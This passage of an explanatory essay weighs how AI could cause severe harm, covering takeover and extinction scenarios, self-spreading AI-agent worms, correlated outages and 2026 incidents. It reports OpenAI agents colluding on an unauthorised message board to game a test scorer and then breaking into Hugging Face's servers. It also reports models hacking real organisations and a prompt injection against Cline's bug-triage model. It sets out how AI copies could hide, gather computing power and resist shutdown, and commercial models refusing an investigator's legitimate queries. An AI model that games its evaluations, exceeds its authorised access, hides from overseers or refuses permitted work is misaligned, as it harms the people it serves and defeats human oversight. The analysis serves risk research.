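*AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software*, an essay for the general public, compares AI with Chernobyl. It argues that an out-of-control AI, like a chain reaction, would have no intent to hurt anyone. The AI would carry out whatever its training had produced, which may differ from what its makers wanted. In the essay's example, a robot vacuum cleaner seems to have learned to remove dust but has in fact learned to fill its bag, so in a home with potted plants it knocks them over and vacuums up the soil. The essay also notes that reactor engineers can rely on well-understood physics, whereas AI developers cannot inspect a trained model for faults as they would ordinary code.

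But the essay goes on to predict that such an AI would break through its containment and kill millions of people with persuasive words and new designs. The meltdown comparison no longer fits, because an agent, unlike a reactor, may look for ways around its safeguards. Finding ways past obstacles is much of what developers train agents to do, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's site. To decide which framing applies, it is therefore better to ask whether the process adapts when people try to stop it than whether it is malicious. A vacuum cleaner that knocks over plants by accident would become an opponent if it learned to wait until its owner had left the room.

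Damage from a meltdown begins at one site, while damage from an AI model could begin in thousands of places at once, because a company can run the same model in all of them. But people can often restore software and data from a backup, which they cannot do with a contaminated town.

### What a war would take

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He sets aside the question of motive and supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities in research and planning coordinate against people. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. He therefore estimates that its developer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, based on a forecasting model in which the first such system appears around 2036. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces and perhaps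 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent computers and run more copies.

People could respond by switching off the servers, so the copies would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit human allies to rent property and computers for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. They could then build up weapons and allies until people hesitated to attack. There would probably be warning signs, but Karnofsky notes that civil wars have them too and can still begin quickly.

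The argument relies on the number of copies rather than the brilliance of each one, but the system it describes is still far beyond the late-2026 baseline. Each copy would have to be able to do anything that a person can do remotely from a computer, whereas OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person a few hours. Even a hundred million copies cannot make up for a weakness they all share, such as poor judgment.

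*Minimum Viable Exterminator*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, requires less of the AI. It describes a system that can design a way to destroy humanity, carry it out, and hold extermination as a lasting goal. The system need not be general. In the essay's example, a program that keeps a language model working towards a goal uses a specialised scientific model to design a weapon and persuades people online to make it. The program need not understand that it would destroy itself too.

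The essay acknowledges that it assumes a small team of human experts could already build such a weapon in principle, and it puts the chance that a system short of AGI would succeed at well below 1%. It argues that a huge number of attempts could make up for the poor odds, since rolling a billion-sided die a hundred million times gives about a 10% chance of seeing a given number. But more attempts help only if each has some chance of success. The essay also expects failed attempts to come first. These might prompt governments to act, but even an attempt that fell far short of extermination could kill thousands of people.

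RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined the most extreme case in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Disease was a plausible route, but a germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a vast, hidden release of much stronger greenhouse gases could.

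According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going after human society had begun to collapse.

If any of the four were missing, the attempt would fail, and none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

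*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control, and could then take as long as it liked over anything else. It gives the example of Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. The reply is right that conquest requires far fewer deaths than extinction. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb the next city, so the example does not show that an AI could take control without physical force. The Observatory also notes that RAND's full report treats two nuclear scenarios as serious risks, in which an AI deceives the people who can order a launch or gains unauthorised control of the weapons. RAND did not count these as extinction threats because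 it expected people to survive a nuclear winter.

### What each framing requires

Because people can also wage a war with AI help, the table divides the war framing in two.

| Requirement | Meltdown | War waged by an AI | War waged by people with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting goal | None; the system may be following its instructions | Yes, and it must survive setbacks | People supply it |
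| Planning | None towards the harm | Yes, against opponents who adapt | People and the AI share it |
| Secrecy | None, if the failure spreads faster than people can react | Until the AI has done the damage or can resist shutdown | Until the attack succeeds; people can do much of the hiding |
| Survival of the human response | Only until the damage is done | The same for a single attack; indefinitely for a takeover | The same for a single attack; people can restart the AI if it fails |
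| Physical means | People have already connected them to the system | The AI must seize, buy or borrow them | People provide or acquire them |

A meltdown requires less capability than a war, because the system does not need a goal, a plan or a way to hide. An accident can damage only what people have already put within the system's reach, whereas an AI at war can work towards targets it cannot yet reach. Capability matters to a meltdown mainly because people give a better system more access and check its work less, so an improvement that makes each task safer could still make a severe accident more likely.

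A meltdown and a war also differ in how much harm they could plausibly cause. A meltdown can be severe, as Chernobyl was, but it could probably kill ten million people only by setting off something that spreads or escalates by itself, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Human extinction by accident is less plausible still, if RAND is right about what it would take. A war could in principle cause any of these levels of harm, but the AI would have to do more to cause greater harm. One successful attack might kill thousands of people. To take over, the AI would also have to withstand everything that people did afterwards, and to cause extinction it would have to be able to keep operating without people.

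### Cases in between

An AI waging a war needs less ability if its opponents defend themselves badly. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov argues that most published scenarios are about whether a very intelligent AI could beat a fairly competent civilisation, and that there should also be scenarios about whether a moderately intelligent one could do catastrophic harm to an incompetent civilisation. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) In Kendiukhov's scenario, the AI is slightly better than people in the fields that matter and cannot rapidly improve itself. It works with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus, slowly and partly in public, while the people who could stop it are busy or unconvinced.

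Kendiukhov's evidence is a list of embarrassing failures. At OpenAI, a coding error reversed the reward in a training run, so a model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. The director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab connected an AI agent to her email, and it deleted messages until she ran to her computer to stop it.

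These examples show that capable organisations make basic mistakes, which is good evidence for the meltdown framing. They are weaker evidence that people would ignore an AI that was openly helping to make a weapon, because in both cases somebody recognised the problem and dealt with it. One reader of the essay added that a disaster caused by mediocre AI might limit itself, because systems that filled the internet with scams and faulty code could disrupt chip-making and research so badly that AI development stopped while most people were still alive.

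People can also supply the planning that an AI lacks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for existential risk concerns systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand what power would allow them to do. A government or terrorist group already has plans and understands power, so it could direct a system that had only the technical skill, just as the makers of Stuxnet directed a computer worm that had no aims. Readers of *Minimum Viable Exterminator* similarly objected that the system need not be an agent or accept extermination as a goal if a person can use it to make the plan.

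People working with an AI could become dangerous before an AI acting alone does, because the combination needs fewer new abilities. It is also easier to defend against, since the people have to buy equipment and send messages, which police can trace. They can also supervise only so many systems at once, a limit that would not apply to an AI directing its own copies.

Some disasters have no single culprit. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, points out that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents leads people to look for someone who could have prevented the harm just before it happened. Dafoe adds a third category, *structural* risks, which arise from the conditions in which everyone acts. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, new forms of warfare and climate change, but it would be hard to blame any one engineer or driver. Similarly, each hospital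 that connects an AI system to its records may be making a reasonable decision, even if together they create an exposure that none of them would have chosen.

Dafoe sees competition as one such cause, because developers in a close race spend less on anything that does not help them win. Critics reply that competition can also improve safety when customers will pay for it, as parents do for children's car seats. But customers do not always want to pay. In the 1950s, only about 2% of Ford buyers chose a $27 seat-belt option. The incentive is weaker still when the victims are not customers, which would be true of many victims in a disaster that killed thousands of people.

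*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, suggests that nuclear winter is a better comparison than nuclear war, because disruption from AI could spread unpredictably from one global system to another. Its examples are disinformation, polarisation and declining trust. None of these meets the threshold for a severe outcome by itself, but each could weaken the response to an accident or an attack.

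### Do AI systems fail like industrial accidents?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure to expect. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is systematic, as it would be if the model were consistently pursuing the wrong goal. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, the researchers call the error incoherent. They divide a model's error as follows:

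error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when all errors are systematic, to 1, when none are.

Suppose a model attempts a coding task 30 times, and its code passes a certain test in 24 of them. The error is 0.2, the share of attempts that failed. Bias² is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. For pass-or-fail tests like this one, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed attempt would succeed if the model tried again. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a related formula based on the probabilities that a model gave to each answer.

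They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions about an AI's attitude to things like being switched off. In most experiments, each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

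On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but errors in the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more systematic than those of small models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more incoherent, though that trend was noisy.

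In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour, but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Critics dispute whether the measurements support this forecast. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning, and that the experiments could not have justified its conclusions about future systems, whatever their results. *The "Hot Mess" paper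 conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence above 0.99, and one critic asked why that should reassure anyone that it would not pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, and that measured trends probably predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. The paper acknowledges that its tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers worry that systematic error would come to dominate if developers trained a model towards a badly chosen goal. The models tested were also well over a year old by late 2026.

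Even if the forecast is right, it is stronger evidence that accidents will happen than that they will be severe. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of suffering a $10 million mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 companies lose a total of $1 billion in a typical year. If the mistakes instead come from a systematic flaw that has a 1% chance each year of being triggered at every company, the average annual loss is the same, but it comes as $100 billion at once. Incoherent errors tend to spread losses out. One such error can cause a severe outcome only if it spreads through tightly coupled systems or happens somewhere as dangerous as a reactor.

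Incoherence does not give much protection against an attack either. A second attempt often fixes an incoherent failure, so an attacker who can retry unnoticed loses little. Averaging also reduces incoherence. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 removes about 97% of it. They point out that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, because many cannot be undone. That would hinder an attacker on steps that allow only one attempt, but not in the planning beforehand.

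### Precautions against accidents and opponents

To prevent a meltdown, engineers try to keep k below 1. They can limit how fast agents act, install automatic halts and leave slack between systems. During the market crash of May 2010, a five-second automatic pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. Companies can also use several different models, so that one systematic flaw cannot affect them all, and keep staff who can do the work by hand. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries should make this kind of resilience a core part of their AI strategies.

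Preparing for a war puts more weight on denying an opponent access and detecting what it hides than preparing for a meltdown does. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that detection currently depends mostly on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. It also warns that models may behave differently when tested. This makes them harder to inspect than reactors, which cannot tell when they are being inspected.

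Some precautions help against both accidents and attacks. Requiring a person's approval before an agent can delete a database or move a large sum of money limits the damage from either. Other precautions help prevent accidents but can also help an attacker. If companies publish details of near misses, others can avoid the same accident, but attackers can also learn from them which defences nearly failed. An automatic halt can stop a runaway failure, but an attacker who can fake the alarm can use it to shut down a hospital's systems.

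A more general objection to planning mainly for accidents is that it leaves people unready for an opponent. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times, and a safety engineer may reasonably be satisfied. But an opponent looks for something the safeguards share, such as one administrator's account that controls them all, and the million-to-one figure does not measure that risk. Accidents still deserve early attention because they require less capability and may become possible first. But a company that has rehearsed only for accidents will not know whether its safeguards share such a weakness until it hires someone to attack them.

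## Could AI agents spreading through computer networks do it?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Worms with no intelligence have stopped hospitals, ports and factories, so a worm driven by an AI agent is an obvious candidate for a low-capability catastrophe. Someone would need to start it only once, and each machine it took over could help it reach the next.

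### How past worms spread and why they stopped

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to disrupt much of the internet in November 1988. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. Morris apparently did not mean to damage anything. The worm checked whether a machine already held a copy, but one time in seven it installed another copy anyway, and the copies piled up until the machines could do little but run them. A friend of his anonymously sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the clogged network delayed them until they were of little use. Administrators disconnected their machines, worked out how the worm got in and shared repairs within days. The United States General Accounting Office put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

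In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread to some 150 countries through a single Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, mostly infecting machines whose owners had not installed the patch. It locked their files and demanded a ransom. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm tried to contact before doing anything else. If the worm got an answer, it shut down. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found that infected English hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the attack, with no difference in deaths in emergency departments.

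NotPetya followed a month later. Russian military hackers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to multinational companies, where it made data unrecoverable. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in about ten days. It recovered a crucial directory of its network only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one machine offline before the worm reached it.

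NotPetya was the most expensive of the three worms, costing about $10 billion in total, a tenth of the working bar for a severe outcome. Each worm had a fixed set of methods, so it could not spread further once defenders had closed those routes. The history also fits both framings of catastrophe, since Morris's worm was an accident and NotPetya was an attack that spread far beyond its apparent target country.

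### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent can examine each machine and choose an attack that suits it. A fix that protects one computer may therefore do nothing for the next, whose weakness might be outdated software or a reused password.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such a worm and released it inside a sealed virtual network. The network resembled a small company's, with 33 machines, including servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model published in 2025, which anyone can download and run on a single high-end graphics processor. The researchers did not retrain the model, but they added software that split the work into stages, kept notes and gave the model tools for routine jobs.

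Each of the 15 runs started from one machine and lasted seven days. On average, the worm installed working copies of itself on 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 62%. It took about five days to reach half the network. This is much slower than an ordinary worm, because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target.

In 954 attempts, the worm found the machine's real weakness 785 times, gained full control 346 times and installed a copy of itself 306 times. About two-thirds of attempts failed, but when one copy failed, another could try the same machine later and often found a different way in. Retries had the same effect in the earlier calculation of ten-step pathways, and here a failed attempt set the worm back almost not at all.

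The worm could also exploit flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The researchers added three machines with such flaws and supplied public information about them. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A company that takes a month to install security updates would therefore be open to attack for most of that month.

However, the network was an easy target, and Guan and colleagues describe it as a worst case. The researchers had put at least one weakness in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. The experiment measured how well the worm could get into weak machines, but not how well it could find a few weak machines among many strong ones or survive while someone was looking for it.

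In the main runs, the copies also used a shared pool of processors that the researchers provided, so they did not have to set up the model again on each captured machine. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who started with one suitable machine. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up the model on a captured machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

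Guan and colleagues gave the worm no means of hiding, and withheld the model's name and parts of the design to make the worm harder to rebuild. They argue that the experiment makes autonomous cyberattack a demonstrated capability rather than a theoretical risk. It does show that an agent can copy itself through a varied network over several generations. But the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off, whereas an uncontrolled outbreak would speed up as new copies infected more machines. The network of 33 machines was too small to show whether the worm's spread would speed up in this way.

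### When copies multiply

Whether an outbreak speeds up depends on the same kind of number, k, that governs a chain of failures. For a worm, k is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it:

k = attempts per day × chance that an attempt succeeds × days before removal

As with other failures, the outbreak dies out if k stays below 1. If k is above 1, the outbreak grows until the worm runs short of vulnerable machines or defenders push k back below 1. Suppose the worm starts on 1,000 machines, and each copy attacks one machine a day and survives for three days.

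| Chance that an attempt succeeds | k | Machines infected in all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | about 1,400 |
| 15% | 0.45 | about 1,800 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 10,000 |
| 33% | 0.99 | 100,000 |
| 35% | 1.05 | 7.3 million after 120 generations, and still growing |

Raising the worm's success rate at breaking in from 10% to 15%, a relative increase of 50%, adds only about 400 machines. Raising it from 30% to 35% turns a local outbreak into a worldwide one, although the spread takes about a year (120 generations of three days each). When k is already far above 1, greater skill mostly brings the same result sooner. A small capability increase therefore matters most when k is just below 1.

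A small improvement in defence matters just as much there. If defenders facing the 35% worm removed each copy after two and a half days instead of three, k would fall to 0.875 and the outbreak would end at about 8,000 machines. A real outbreak would also slow as it ran out of the most vulnerable machines, an effect not included in the table.

These values are close to those in the experiment. The 954 attempts come to about nine a day in each run, and perhaps ten copies were at work on an average day, so each copy made roughly one attempt a day. With a success rate of 32% on a network where every machine is weak, a copy would have to survive for a little over three days to replace itself. If only one machine in five were weak and the worm spent as much time on the strong ones, about 6% of attempts would succeed and a copy would have to survive for more than two weeks. That period would be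 shorter if the worm quickly recognised machines it could not break into.

The experiment also suggests that a model better at programming would help the worm spread. In 439 cases the worm found the weakness but failed to gain control, and in 288 of these it had chosen a suitable approach but written faulty code. If a slightly better model succeeded in half of those 288 cases, the share of all attempts that ended in a new copy would rise from 32% to about 45%. This would raise k by about 40%, enough to take a worm's k from 0.75 to 1.06. Because the experiment used a model from 2025, the late-2026 baseline may already include some of this improvement.

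### The break-ins of 2026

Several AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026. None of the known cases involved a self-copying worm, but they show what agents do when they can reach other people's computers.

The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed it for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using message logs and about 1,300 records of individual agents. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work alone, and a fault in the test made some of their tasks impossible. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in about five days. Many worked together on ways to trick the program that scored the test. On July 11 that work grew into the attack, in which about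 700 agents took part.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack although they had recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent acted as an organiser and handed out hundreds of jobs, and some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the rest. The evidence is limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

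Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, but the agents worked towards it for days and adapted when something failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and attributes them mainly to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour had first appeared in OpenAI's research systems in May, so the company had more than two months in which it might have noticed.

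The harm was small. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. A second company, Modal Labs, said an OpenAI agent had also got into its systems (Fortune, 2026). The harm could have been far greater if the agents had altered Hugging Face's public models, because people download them worldwide.

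The attack also differed from a worm in how it grew. OpenAI had started every agent, and the agents did not copy themselves. They passed a plan on to other agents that were already running. Activity fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, a drop that Wijk and colleagues could not fully explain. If the agents had been able to start new copies elsewhere, the end of those runs would not have been enough to stop them.

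At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests since April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests were wrongly set up, and a harmful software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. The models were carrying out a hacking task, so the accident seems to have been mostly that real targets were within reach. The reported harm was again tiny compared with a severe outcome. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

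In other cases, people chose the goal. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. The hacker relied on weak passwords and moved on whenever a target was well defended. This strategy is reasonable for someone who wants many victims and does not care which, and a worm could use it too.

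A different attacker slipped a harmful instruction to the AI model that sorted bug reports for Cline, a popular coding assistant. This led to an official update that installed a second AI agent, with full access, on about 4,000 users' machines. That agent had no orders to do anything, so the direct harm was slight. In March, software developer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) predicted in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* that a true worm would start the same way, in a project that lets AI review code, and then use the passwords it found there to enter other projects.

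### How far stronger models get

The worm in the experiment used a small model, so tests of the strongest models give some idea of what a worm with a better model could do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied both parts of the problem.

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the abilities an AI would need to copy itself without permission: obtaining computing power and money, taking a copy of its own parameters, installing that copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 when only the hardest versions counted. It could rent computers from simple providers and write programs that spread themselves, but it did badly at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The model was well over a year old by late 2026, so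 these results are best read as a minimum for current models.

To test AI attacks on networks, AISI built an imitation company network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, which had a larger budget, reached step 22. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, which was also the main weakness of the worm experiment.

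The jump from a best run of 22 steps to several complete takeovers took about two months, which fits the earlier point that modest gains on each step can add up to a large gain on a long task. In the AISI study, using ten times as much computing power also improved results by up to 59%, and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

So far, though, an attacker who wants a worm has to choose between a more capable model and one that its developer can't cut off. The strongest models in these tests run on computers that their developers control, so a developer can close the attacker's account. An attacker can run an open-weight model without an account, but the one that Guan and colleagues used wrote faulty code in about a third of the cases in which it had found the right weakness. The choice will become easier as small open models improve, so progress in models that fit on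 one processor may be a better warning sign for this pathway than progress at the frontier.

### Would the brakes hold?

The programmer Matthew Honnibal has called one version of this danger a "clownpocalypse", a disaster caused by mediocre agents and careless security, without superintelligence. The incidents of 2026 support the claim about careless security. Cline let strangers give instructions to an agent that could affect its official releases, and Krebs on Security reports that hundreds of people had left the controls of their personal agents open to anyone on the internet. Carelessness explains how an outbreak would start, but whether it would cause $100 billion in damage depends on how well several brakes work.

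The cost of computing limits how far AI agents can spread. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical open-source agent that pays for its own computers, perhaps through scams and ransom demands, and multiplies wherever it makes a profit. The essay gives about a 35% chance that something vaguely like this will happen in the next few years. One reader replied that such an agent could not survive in a competitive market, because any company could run the same model more cheaply on its own equipment. The reader added that organised criminals would have the same advantage over an agent working alone.

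The reply is persuasive about agents that pay for their computing power, but a worm steals its computing power and is limited by the hardware it can capture. Most office computers cannot run a capable model, so copies on those machines have to use a model running on a captured machine that can. In the experiment, 5 of the 33 machines represented computers with suitable processors. If only one in a thousand machines on a real network had such processors, each of those machines would have to serve a great many copies, and the worm would slow down. Data centres have many such processors, so they would be the most valuable targets, but they are also among the places most likely to have professional defenders.

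The worm's slowness also helps defenders. WannaCry spread around the world in a day, whereas the experimental worm took five days to spread to 17 machines. The experimental worm also made no attempt to hide, and it left consistent traces that monitoring software could recognise. Guan and colleagues expect both advantages to shrink, since models will run faster and an attacker could tell the same model to cover its tracks. Dividing a network into sections that cannot freely reach one another would still work against such a worm, because it limits what each captured machine can reach, whatever weakness the worm finds.

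Defenders can use AI as well. Hugging Face first noticed the July attack through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but those refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's questions from an attacker's, so the staff had to switch to an open-weight model on their own computers. An organisation without such a model ready would lose time during an outbreak, when half a day can determine whether k is 1.05 or below 0.9.

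Software flaws take longer to repair than to find. An AI can find a flaw in a hospital's software in minutes, but the hospital may need weeks to test the repair on machines that patients depend on, and for some old equipment no repair exists. A worm that tries many approaches is most dangerous to organisations like these. The 600 devices that the low-skilled hacker compromised show that many owners have not taken the simplest precautions, and AI-assisted repair will not reach these owners unless suppliers install it.

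A reader of *The Agentic Clusterfuck* predicted that the first worm driven by a language model and able to copy itself without help would appear outside the laboratory by July 2027. That seems plausible, since the experiment has already combined the parts. But the first one will probably be a costly nuisance rather than a catastrophe, because it will meet defences that the experiment left out and will have to keep k above 1 for a long time to spread widely.

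### What $100 billion would take

Maersk lost about $6,000 for each computer and server it had to reinstall. Taking that as a rough guide, a worm would have to wreck about 16 million machines to cause $100 billion of damage, many times the few hundred thousand that WannaCry infected. Fewer would be enough if the machines ran ports, payment systems or power stations, because most of the cost would then fall on everyone who depends on those services.

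The damage also depends on what the worm does after it arrives. A worm that only copies itself depends on the infected machines' processors, so disabling those machines would hinder it. If cleanup cost $500 a machine, even 16 million infections would cost $8 billion. Many copies running on the same machine could do more harm, as they did in 1988, but destruction on NotPetya's scale would most likely need a person who wanted it. That person would not have to guide the worm or know much about the victims' systems. They would only need to add a destructive instruction and a date, so that the worm had time to spread before anyone had a strong reason to look for it.

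A repeat of NotPetya with an agent in place of fixed code therefore looks possible with little or no increase in capability, although its maker would still have to get past real defences. To do ten times as much damage, the worm would have to be better than anything in these experiments at hiding or at getting into well-run networks. Better code from a small model would help it get into those networks. No published test of an agent worm has measured how well it hides, so it is uncertain how much more capability the worm would need.

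Deaths are harder to predict. WannaCry caused no measurable rise in deaths in English emergency departments, but most of the affected hospitals recovered within about a week and could send patients elsewhere. If a worm disabled most of a country's hospitals for a month during a winter epidemic, there would be no other hospitals to take their patients.

An attacker might also avoid the growth condition by spreading an agent through a software update. The attacker who put an unwanted agent on 4,000 machines through a Cline update did not have to break into any of them, because their owners had already agreed to install whatever Cline sent. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which was not an attack, reached millions of machines in a similar way.

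## Can the harm become severe with no gain in capability?

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 involved no AI, but it did enormous damage because so many organisations had installed the same program. AI systems could do similar damage without improving, if enough organisations used the same one. In that case, the increase in capability needed for severe harm (d) would be zero, and only access and exposure would grow.

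The harm could arrive suddenly, if one fault hit many organisations on the same day. It could also build up slowly, if many smaller harms weakened the institutions that would normally deal with them. The evidence about sudden harm is much better, because ordinary software has already caused it on a smaller scale.

### One fault in many places

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can catch attacks early. On July 19, 2024, the company sent its customers a small file describing new threats to look for. The file made the software read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they started, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

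*The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported Microsoft's estimate that CrowdStrike's update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Most came back within days. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines running its software were online by July 24, and about 99% by July 29. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% was practically a full recovery.

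*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*, by Parametrix, which models and insures such outages, estimates that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion. Health care lost $1.94 billion of this, finance $1.15 billion and air travel $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The estimate counts only lost revenue and extra costs. It leaves out smaller companies, governments and foreign companies, so the worldwide loss must have been larger.

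An outage like this is a *correlated failure*, in which many organisations fail together because they depend on the same thing. In the earlier example of 10,000 companies that each had a 1% chance a year of a costly mistake, the failures were either independent or all simultaneous. Real failures are likely to fall somewhere in between. The standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly number of failures varies around its average of 100, is

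√(n × q × (1 − q) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of companies, q is the chance that each one fails, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If failures are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 10, so a year with 300 failures practically never happens. If ρ is just 0.05, the standard deviation is about 223, and a year with several hundred failures is likely to come sooner or later.

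Buying from different AI developers may protect companies from this less than they expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of more accurate models were especially closely correlated, even when the models came from different companies.

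Even so, agents would not usually fail as uniformly as the CrowdStrike machines did, because a language model's output depends on what each customer gives it. Thousands of agents would fail on the same day only if they shared a trigger, such as an update that changes the model's behaviour or a web page that many of them read. The simplest trigger is an outage at the developer. Companies that no longer employed people who could do the model's work would then have to stop, even though the model had made no mistake. In October 2025, a fault in an automated system at Amazon's cloud business interrupted many popular websites and apps for much of a day.

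### Programs that set one another off

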